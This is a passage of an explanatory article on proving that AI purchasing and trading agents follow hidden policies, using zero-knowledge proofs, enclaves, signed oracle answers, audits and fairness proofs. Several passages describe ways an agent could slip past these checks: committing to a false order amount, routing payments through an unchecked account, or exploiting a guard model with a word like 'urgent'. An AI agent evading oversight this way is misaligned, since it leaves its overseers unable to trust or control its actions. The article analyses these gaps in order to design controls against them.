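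A typical conversation in the benchmark breaks about six rules, and a model that finds only five of them fails the test but would still correctly deny the action. Small errors also add up, so a model that judged each of 29 rules correctly 96.5% of the time, independently, would get all 29 right only about 36% of the time. The results therefore do not mean that GPT-5.5 would give the wrong verdict on 65% of payments under a policy with exceptions.

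Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the benchmark. Other language models chose the benchmark's reference answers by majority vote, and human experts agreed with those answers in just over 90% of the cases they sampled. The newest models may do better than those in the study, which dates from June 2026.

The types of mistake are still relevant to a purchasing policy. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, but missed other details that ruled it out. A supplier could exploit this by writing "urgent" on an ordinary invoice to try to trigger the emergency exception.

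Checking one rule at a time raised the larger guard model's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. But a policy with 29 rules would then need 29 runs of the model for each payment. In an enclave this would mostly mean a longer wait or more servers, whereas with zero-knowledge proofs the company would have to prove all 29 runs.

Language models also make mistakes on rules that ordinary software applies easily. When Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review their airline results, it classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour cancellation deadline. So the purchasing company would do better to compile its spending limit and blocklist into exact rules, even if it needs a model or a person to decide what counts as an emergency.

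## What if the decision depends on outside facts or human judgement?

The purchasing policy needs only the amount and the supplier's number, which the seller can see, but many rules need facts that the seller cannot check. Suppose the company adds a secret rule that it pays only suppliers with a credit score of at least 60. The policy engine gets the score from a credit bureau and adds it to the witness. If the bureau reports 45 and the engine enters 75, every equation in the circuit still holds and the proof is valid. The proof shows that the company applied the rule to the number 75, but it doesn't show that 75 was the supplier's score.

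### A valid proof about the wrong number

Gopalakrishna encountered this problem with the system described earlier, in which a trading agent proves that a client's secret order is within a public cap. In the test case, the order is $7.35 million and the cap is $10 million. A gateway checks the proofs, and a governance team signs the list of permitted checks, so an agent cannot substitute a looser cap.

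The trading agent commits to the amount *v* by publishing

*C* = *vG* + *rH*,

where *G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a random number that keeps *v* secret. Anyone can subtract *C* from cap · *G* to get a commitment to cap − *v* without learning *v*. The agent then proves that *v* and cap − *v* each fit in 32 bits, much like the range check for the $1,800 payment. The gateway calculates the second commitment itself, so the agent cannot use a different amount for each check.

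The 6.2-millisecond proving time mentioned earlier is for a 608-byte proof about a single range. A cap check needs two ranges, so it probably takes about twice as long, which is still quick enough for most agents. A simpler version of the software, written to be easy to audit, took about 1.5 seconds for the whole process.

The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs replayed for a different order, and 2,000 random forgeries. But the agent didn't commit to a false amount in any of the tests. An agent with a $12.5 million order could commit to $7.35 million and make a valid proof about that number. The proof includes the order's reference number but doesn't tie the order to the committed amount, so that amount may differ from the one in the company's records. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

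### Getting the fact from its source

Gopalakrishna suggests two ways to close the gap. The better one is to run the prover next to the database that holds the order and have the database sign the commitment, so the agent never handles the amount. Alternatively, the database can send the agent a signed amount, and the agent makes the proof. This is easier to add to an existing system, but the agent sees the amount. Either way, the company has to refuse any order that arrives without a proof, or the agent could skip the check.

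To give outsiders evidence that the right program read the database, Gopalakrishna combines the proof with a signed document from a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The document contains a hash of the commitment and the request, which prevents someone from attaching a genuine document to a different commitment. The proof also depends on a hash of the document, so a valid proof can't be presented with a document from some other program.

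The tests of this design used a mock signing authority whose key anyone could derive, so they show that the parts work together but not that the system is secure. Even on real hardware, the enclave could receive false data. AWS's Nitro Enclaves have no network connection of their own and receive data through the host server, so if the host supplies a false record, the enclave signs a statement about it. To prevent this, the enclave needs an encrypted connection to the database that the host can relay but not read or change. The enclave's program also has to include the information it uses to recognize the real database, so that the host cannot redirect it to a fake one. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but has not built it.

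Many outside services do not sign their answers, but most use TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a proof that a TLS session with a named server delivered certain data and that the agent's program processed the data correctly. The proof keeps the data and the session key secret. The purchasing company could use such a proof to show that the credit bureau's server sent a score of at least 60.

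However, both ends of a TLS session hold the same key, so the company could encrypt a false score itself and give it a valid authentication tag. An independent party has to take part in the session to rule this out, for example by holding a share of the key until the bureau's reply has arrived. The design in *Binding Agent ID* also publishes a plain hash of the data, so an outsider could find a short reply by checking guesses against the hash, as with an unsalted spending cap.

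Reliable evidence of where a fact came from does not show that the fact is true. The bureau may have made a mistake, or the company may reuse January's good score in December. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) suggests including the database's version in the question that the source signs. A seller could then reject an answer from an old version, but would still depend on the bureau to get the current one right.

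### Questions that no circuit can answer

A circuit can compare a credit score with 60, but some rules require a judgement, such as whether a message to a client is appropriate. Gopalakrishna's gateway can record the inputs and output of such a judgement, but it cannot prove that the judgement was right. Fatonie and colleagues similarly warn that a verdict under ERC-8354 "proves execution, not judgement".

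Chiesa and colleagues study whether a proof could cover the judgement too. They represent the outside source as a function *f*, called an oracle, which a program can question but whose workings it cannot see. An oracle-aided computation is one that asks an oracle questions along the way. If *D* is the program, *x* the public information and *w* the secret witness, the claim to prove is that there is some *w* for which

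*D*^*f*(*x*, *w*) = 1,

where 1 means that the program accepts.

In one of their examples, an employer needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, but the employee does not want to hand over medical records. An AI system drafts an assessment from the records. The program *D* asks a physician the medical questions needed to check the assessment, and accepts it if the answers support its conclusion. In another example, a company wants to show a possible partner that a secret drug molecule has certain properties. The partner could test a sample, but could also use it to work out the molecule's structure.

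In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, any claim has a zero-knowledge proof if a computer can efficiently check the secret evidence for it. But their method needs a full description of the check, and nobody can write a physician's judgement or a chemical experiment as a set of equations.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that no general solution exists for oracle-aided computations, even if the goal is only witness hiding, a weaker form of privacy than zero knowledge. A witness-hiding protocol may reveal part of the witness, but the verifier must not be able to recover all of it or find another witness that passes the same check. For instance, the employer could learn some details of the medical records, but not enough to reconstruct them.

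The theorem concerns a random oracle, which gives an independent random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated. For at least one computation that uses such an oracle, no reliable protocol is witness hiding. This holds even if the verifier can take much longer than the computation, as long as its time does not grow exponentially.

### The hidden row of zeros

The proof uses a table of random bits with 2^*m* rows and *m* columns. Each row has a label of *m* bits. The oracle takes a row label and a column number and reveals the bit at that position. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is that row's label.

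Anyone who knows the label can check the claim with *m* questions. Someone without the label has no practical way to find the row when *m* is large, because each row has a 1 in 2^*m* chance of being all zeros. With *m* = 128, a person who read a trillion rows would have less than a 1 in 10^26 chance of finding one that is all zeros.

A cheating prover can invent such a row. It picks a label at random and runs the honest prover's program, but intercepts the program's questions to the oracle. Whenever the program asks about the chosen row, the cheat answers zero. In this small example with *m* = 3, the cheat has chosen row 101:

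| Row | Real bits | Bits the cheat gives the honest program |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

The real table has no row of zeros, so the verifier should reject the claim. If the bits in the right-hand column were the real ones and the prover were honest, the verifier should accept. The prover sends the same messages in both cases, because the same program receives the same answers. The verifier also gets the same answers from the oracle, unless it asks about row 101.

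A verifier that never reads row 101 therefore makes the same decision in both cases and is wrong in one of them. To be reliable, it has to read the row, which requires the row's label, and that label is the witness. The verifier could not realistically have found the label alone, so the label must have come from the prover.

Chiesa and colleagues also put a number on this. Let α be the chance of rejecting a true claim, β the chance of accepting a false one, and ε the chance that the verifier can produce a witness afterwards. Then

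α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 2^−*m*)^(2^*m*),

which is about 0.37 for large *m*. The right-hand side is the chance that a random table has no row of zeros. If α and β are each 1%, ε is at least about 35%. The proof obtains this figure from tables with exactly one row of zeros, which make up about 37% of all tables, so the verifier learns the label in roughly 95% of those.

The table is a simplified version of the drug example. Each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed. A partner who wants to check a result has to send the molecule's structure to the laboratory, and so has to know it. A commitment to the molecule would not solve this, because it fixes which molecule the company means but not how the molecule performed in the tests.

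### Would spot checks or a second prover help?

The row of zeros is an extreme case, because changing a single bit can make a true claim false. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Asking several experts and taking the majority view can make a judgement more robust. If a false claim requires at least 10% of the answers to be wrong, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a wrong one.

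Spot checks can save a lot of work. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, tested computations with up to 67 million questions to an oracle, and their verifier typically needed to ask only about 76. But these methods don't make checking more private. Chiesa and colleagues point out that even one question about whether a molecule binds to a target reveals the whole molecule to the verifier.

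Another proposal is debate, in which one AI system argues for a claim, a second argues against it, and a weaker judge decides. Debate can let the judge check long computations quickly if at least one side is honest, but it does not avoid the privacy problem.

If both sides know the witness, a dishonest side can send it to the judge. Suppose instead that only the side making the claim knows it. A single verifier can then run both the opponent's program and the judge's. If the debate hid the witness from both of them, it would give a witness-hiding protocol between one prover and this combined verifier, which the theorem rules out for the table. This argument applies only if the honest opponent's program runs in a reasonable time.

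### Signed answers

The verifier had to read row 101 because it couldn't otherwise tell whether the prover's answers came from the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues solve this by having the oracle sign each answer together with the question. Anyone with the oracle's public key can then check an answer without asking the question again. The cheating prover would have to forge signatures for the zeros it invented.

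The prover could send the verifier every question, answer and signature, but the questions may contain the secret. Instead, it keeps them all in the witness and makes a zero-knowledge proof about them. For a hidden purchasing policy, the statement would be:

"I know a policy *P* that matches *C*, and a list of questions, answers and signatures, such that

- applying *P* to payment *a* leads to these questions and, with these answers, gives 'allow';
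- each signature is valid for its question and answer."

Checking this is an ordinary computation, because the circuit only has to verify the physician's signature, not reproduce the physician's judgement. To prove a false claim, the prover would need a valid signature on at least one false answer, which it cannot forge. The words "I know" matter here too, because a proof that the signatures merely exist would not be enough. Goldwasser and Kalai note that a valid signature for a false answer may exist as a string of bits, even though nobody can find it.

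Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every oracle and every oracle-aided computation, if hash functions remain secure even against an attacker who can question the oracle. The verifier's work grows very slowly with the length of the computation. A cheating prover could pass one round of their protocol about three-quarters of the time, but 100 rounds reduce that chance to less than one in a trillion. They designed the protocol to show that such proofs are possible, and suggest replacing parts of it with a modern proof system for practical use. Each question to the oracle would still add work for the prover, because checking a signature in a circuit takes many more equations than comparing two numbers.

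Goldwasser and Kalai independently use signed answers to make short proofs that anyone can check without contacting the source. An agent can extend its proof after each step instead of starting again. This would suit an auditor who reviews a long series of payments, perhaps after the source has gone offline. Their proofs are not designed to keep the data secret, so a company with a hidden policy would also need a zero-knowledge method.

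### Who signs, and what do they see?

In the medical example the physician signs, and in the drug example the laboratory does. For a database or a model, the signer can be a trusted execution environment. The signer sees every question, even though the verifier sees none, so the zero-knowledge proof cannot prevent the laboratory from leaking the molecule. Everyone therefore has to trust the signer to give only genuine answers, protect the signing key and keep the questions confidential.

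The signer's independence matters as much as the cryptography. Suppose the purchasing policy allows payments above $2,500 in an emergency, and a manager at the company signs a statement that there is an emergency. The seller gets evidence that a manager approved the exception, which may be enough to stop the company disowning the purchase later. But a dishonest manager could sign a false statement, so an investor who wanted to know whether the emergency was real would need a signature from someone outside the company.

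People also differ from the oracles in the theorem, which always give the same answer to the same question. A reviewer might refuse a request on Monday and approve it on Tuesday, and the company could then use only the approval. In the scheme by Chiesa and colleagues, the signer reuses its earlier signature when a question is repeated. A human reviewer could keep a record and reuse earlier answers, but would also have to notice when the company had only reworded a question.

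### When does a question reveal the policy?

The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that some oracle-aided computations have no private proof, though others may have one. The table also has no patterns, whereas similar molecules often behave similarly in real tests, so a real partner might learn something useful by asking about related molecules. The theorem therefore does not rule out private checking for any particular drug, medical record or policy.

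It also has no bearing on rules that are ordinary computations. The spending cap and the blocklist need no oracle, and neither does a neural network that the prover can express as equations. For a policy that does need one, the risk depends on whether the company has to put part of the policy into its question. It can often ask a less revealing one:

| Question for the outside source | What it reveals | A less revealing question |
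|---|---|---|
| Is supplier 731's credit score at least 60? | The secret threshold | What is supplier 731's credit score? |
| Does supplier 731 share an owner with any of these 40 companies? | The whole blocklist | Who owns each of our 5,000 suppliers? |
| Would this outage cost more than $50,000, our threshold for an emergency? | The definition of an emergency | How much would this outage cost? |
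| Is this purchase in the spirit of the attached policy? | The whole policy | Possibly none |

In the first three rows, the company can ask a source for a fact and make the secret comparison inside the circuit. If the seller can ask the source the same question, the answer can be part of the public input, and an ordinary zero-knowledge proof is enough. If the answer is confidential, the source can sign it and the company can keep it in the witness.

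The choice of source can still hint at what the policy contains. In the signed-answer scheme, the verifier knows the signer's public key, so a seller who sees the credit bureau's key can guess that the policy uses credit scores. To hide this, the company could ask the same sources about every payment, whatever its current rules, much as a fixed interpreter makes every type of comparison, but it would then pay for some answers it did not need.

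The last row is much harder to fix, because the reviewer cannot judge the spirit of a policy without reading it. A seller who wanted to repeat the review would have to read the policy too. With signed answers, the seller does not need to read it, but the company still has to show it to a reviewer the seller trusts.

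## Who can tell whether the hidden rules are the right ones?

A seller who checks proofs learns that the company applied its hidden rules, but not whether those rules are sensible. A policy that allows every payment produces valid proofs, and so does one that refuses all suppliers from one town.

Fatonie and colleagues therefore forbid developers to treat a verdict as evidence that the policy is safe. But they recommend that, after each approved action, the payment system record in a public registry that the agent satisfied its policy. An agent with an "always allow" policy could build up a long, accurate record of compliance this way. Each entry is labeled to show that the verdict came from a secret policy, but the label helps only readers who know what that implies.

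### An interpreter that misreads the rules

Good rules can still give bad verdicts if the interpreter applies them incorrectly. Suppose the interpreter checks only the first 32 names on any blocklist. The company's list has 40 names, so the last eight suppliers always get through. Each proof is still valid, because it shows only that the committed interpreter ran on the committed rules.

Fatonie and colleagues call the missing guarantee "interpreter-level fidelity", meaning the interpreter implements the policy the company intended. An interpreter that makes the same mistake every time produces proofs as valid as those of a correct one. The researchers suggest a public register of each interpreter's origins, with its specification, code, earlier versions and details of its review. Entries would be signed and permanent. The register could not prevent false entries, but investigators could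 trace them to whoever signed them.

If the interpreter is public, an outside expert can learn more by testing it on policies with known answers. The mistake above could show up in a test with a 40-name blocklist, but not in one with 10 names. The expert also has to confirm that the published code matches the verification key in use. Fatonie and colleagues advise treating an unannounced change of key as if the company had revoked its policy.

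### Payments that nobody checked

A proof about one payment does not show that the company checks all its payments. Under ERC-8354, the proofs control only money held in contracts that require them. If the company also has an ordinary bank account, its agent could make every questionable payment from there, and the proofs for the other payments would still be valid.

This matters little to a seller with a proof for its own sale, but much more to the investor described earlier, who wants to know whether a trading agent stayed within its limits for a whole quarter. On a public blockchain, the guard publishes a record of each used verdict, so the investor can match every withdrawal from a known account with one. But the investor needs another source, such as an auditor, to learn which accounts exist.

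Records from several independent parties make omissions harder to hide. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes this for secret surveillance orders. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies each publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove that their behaviour is consistent. They also calculate overall statistics together without showing each other individual cases. In the purchasing example, suppliers could send an auditor a commitment to each payment they receive, although a supplier colluding with the agent would not send one.

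### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for what commitments and proofs can establish. It means that an organization makes its decisions under "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". They break this down into four conditions:

- The organization used the same policy for every decision.
- It fixed the policy before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
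- The policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random inputs.

The idea comes from due process in US law, which requires rules to be general and not aimed at individuals. A commitment with a reliable date helps meet this requirement only if the organization makes it before knowing whom the rules will affect. The purchasing company already knows its 5,000 suppliers, so it could write a rule against one of them and commit to it months in advance.

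The US diversity visa lottery, which Kroll and colleagues use as their main example, is a better fit. The lottery for the 2012 fiscal year initially produced wrong results because of programming errors and poor management. The State Department could commit to its software and the applications before anyone chose the random numbers, and then prove that the winners followed from all three. The department would still have difficulty proving that officials had not added fake applicants, which is another version of the unchecked-payments problem.

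Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. They think technical tools can also help with some substantive goals, such as showing that a lender's formula ignores race. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that such tools cannot prevent discrimination on their own, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than the code. For example, a rule that suppliers must have traded for ten years ignores the owner's sex, but it will refuse more women if women in that industry have mostly founded their firms recently. Kroll and colleagues also recognize that a rule can ignore an attribute and still discriminate, so they and Kim mainly disagree about how much technical tools can contribute.

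### Showing the rules to an auditor

The simplest way to find out whether hidden rules are reasonable is to let someone trustworthy read them. ERC-8354 allows for this:

1. The auditor picks a past payment and looks up the policy commitment that applied to it.
2. The company hands over the rules in force at the time, including any salt.
3. The auditor hashes them and compares the result with the commitment.
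4. The auditor reads the rules and applies them to the payment, preferably with separate software.

The hash comparison stops the company from showing the auditor better rules than the ones it used, and the separate software can expose an interpreter that applies the rules incorrectly. The company has to keep every old version, because if it overwrote an old commitment, the auditor would have nothing to compare the rules with, even though the old proofs would still pass. A contract could let the auditor assume the worst if the company cannot produce the rules, much as a court can when someone destroys evidence.

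Fatonie and colleagues encourage companies to publish who can demand to see the rules, on what grounds and how quickly. They consider a company unaccountable if it won't show its rules to anyone, even if it can prove that it followed them.

*When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that refusing a check amounts to admitting guilt if the check would reveal nothing an organization may legitimately hide. One example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that ignored a method for proving that it still held its customers' money and turned out to have spent billions of it. But one guilty company does not show how often innocent ones refuse, and they may have good reasons, such as the cost. A refusal is more suspicious when the check is as cheap and private as showing two rules to an accountant.

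*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors are less practical for AI models because the auditor needs specialist skills, strong security and access to trade secrets, and both sides have to trust it. These are smaller problems for a short written policy, so showing it to an auditor is probably the best choice for most companies. The cryptographic alternatives below make more sense when the two sides cannot agree on an auditor.

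### Revealing part of the rules

A company can use the revealable commitments described earlier to publish some of the equations in its hidden function. Namboothiry calls a value "locked" if a published equation uses it and no unpublished equation does.

The purchasing company could publish the equations that handle a supplier's country and prove that no secret rule uses the country directly. The published equations must not pass the country to the secret rules under another name.

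For the same reason, Namboothiry's example of a bail algorithm that hashes each defendant's name, race and gender needs care. If the algorithm hashes gender separately, each gender gets its own hash, and the secret part can treat those hashes differently. Publishing equations that discard the field would be safer, but the secret part could still use a postcode that correlates with race.

### Proving a property of the whole policy

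A company can also keep all its rules hidden and prove a fact about them, such as how often they refuse a certain group. Researchers have mostly developed these methods for AI models. ZkAudit, the system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, has two stages:

1. The developer commits to the training data and the model's weights, and proves that training on the data produced those weights.
2. Someone requests an audit, which can be any function *F* of the data and the weights. The developer calculates *F* and proves that the answer is right.

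The purchasing company would need only the second stage, because nobody trained its policy. ZkAudit's test audits used an image classifier and a simple recommender system:

| Question | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank an item suspiciously low? (within 5 percentage points) | Check 600 random samples | $0.42 |
| The same, within 1 percentage point | Check 14,979 random samples | $10.59 |
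| Did the developer train on a copyrighted image? | Compare it with 1,020 training images | $108 |
| How would different inputs change the recommendations? | Train the model twice | $8,456 |

The sample sizes follow from a standard bound. To estimate a share to within ε, with at most a probability δ of missing by more, it is enough to take

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random samples. With δ = 10%, this gives 600 samples for ε = 0.05 and 14,979 for ε = 0.01. An estimate five times as precise needs 25 times as many samples, and cost about 25 times as much here.

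The cheaper audits probably exclude the cost of proving the original training, since the audit that repeats the training is so much more expensive. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is still substantially harder than proving a single answer. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated training data.

### Is a fairness proof enough?

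Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use proofs to check whether a hidden model treats two groups similarly. One of their measures is demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. For groups *a* and *b*, the model passes if

|*P*(allow | *a*) − *P*(allow | *b*)| ≤ θ,

where θ is a public threshold. If the purchasing company approved 95% of payments to established suppliers and 88% to new ones, the gap would be 7 percentage points, and the policy would fail with a threshold of 5.

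In OATH, a company first proves that its model is fair on a private set of test data. Customers then use the model without waiting for a zero-knowledge proof each time. They give the auditor commitments to their queries, so the company cannot change the record later. Finally, the auditor chooses a random sample of past queries, and the company proves that the certified model answered them and that the outcomes were fair across the real queries.

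As with the spot checks described earlier, a small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, 459 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

The part of OATH that customers wait for took 0.23 seconds. The later audit averaged 9.7 seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters. An earlier system, FairProof, kept customers waiting 236 seconds with a model of only 130 parameters, although it proved a different kind of fairness. *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's for simple models when both use the same underlying proof system.

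The choice of test data matters as much as the speed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) found that six of nine published certification schemes at least partly fail to guarantee how a model behaves in use. OATH, which shares an author with that study, was one of the three that passed. The study recommends fresh test data that is independent of the model, so the purchasing company should commit to its policy before it sees the auditor's test payments.

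*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits on request. For a constant stream of decisions, it recommends proving only a random sample of them, or using trusted execution environments if the parties trust the hardware.

A fairness proof covers only the measure someone chose. For example, a policy that allows every payment and a policy that refuses every payment both pass the demographic parity test with a gap of zero, because the approval rate is the same for both groups, at 100% under the first policy and 0% under the second.

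### What can a refused person do?

None of these methods lets a supplier find out why it was refused. The supplier may have a valid complaint, for instance that a credit bureau confused it with a bankrupt firm of the same name, but it cannot point out the mistake if it does not know that the company looked at its credit score. Fatonie and colleagues accept this as a drawback of hiding the rules.

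An appeal body could see the rules in confidence and check the facts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes evidence for applicants and appeal boards, whose needs differ from a safety regulator's. It uses trusted execution environments because zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

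EU law gives some people a right to an explanation. In the Austrian case described earlier (C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria), the EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that it may be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, but that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court also held that national law cannot deny access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are involved.

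A zero-knowledge proof could support such an explanation. A lender could tell a customer that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €300 a month higher, and prove it by applying the committed formula to the altered application. However, each explanation reveals a little of the formula, so someone who collected many could reconstruct much of it.

Only individuals have this right, and it covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it would not help most of the purchasing company's suppliers. The EU's AI Act separately gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, a right to an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both laws, so companies need to check the current text.

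### When is secrecy justified?

The main argument against publishing the rules is that it helps people evade them. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) warn in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that requiring regulators to disclose their algorithmic tools may make those tools easy to circumvent.

The strength of this argument depends on what people would do to get around the rule. If a lender announces that it favours people who pay their bills on time, applicants can respond by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. But if a company announces that it flags round amounts billed at weekends, a fraudster can avoid the flag by submitting a false bill for $1,913 on a Monday. Secrecy is also easier to justify when a wrong refusal does little harm and a person can quickly correct it.

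| Decision | How people might evade a published rule | Harm from a wrong refusal | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks on payments | Change the amount or date | Usually a delay | Secret rules, an auditor and quick human review |
| Small company purchases | Split an order | A lost sale | A secret cap, with the rules open to an agreed auditor |
| Loans | Often by improving their finances, sometimes by lying | Losing a home or business | Published criteria and an explanation of each refusal |
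| Bail | Sometimes by giving false information | Time in jail | Published criteria, reasons and a hearing |

Namboothiry expects governments to keep bail algorithms secret so that people can't exploit them. That may justify hiding a few details, but someone in jail has a much stronger claim to know the reasons for the decision than a supplier who has lost a sale.

The purchasing company can also disclose more of its rules to some people than to others. A supplier can already find out that it is on the blocklist by sending a $10 bill, so the company would lose little by telling each blocked supplier directly and letting it appeal. The company could still keep the other 39 names secret from that supplier.
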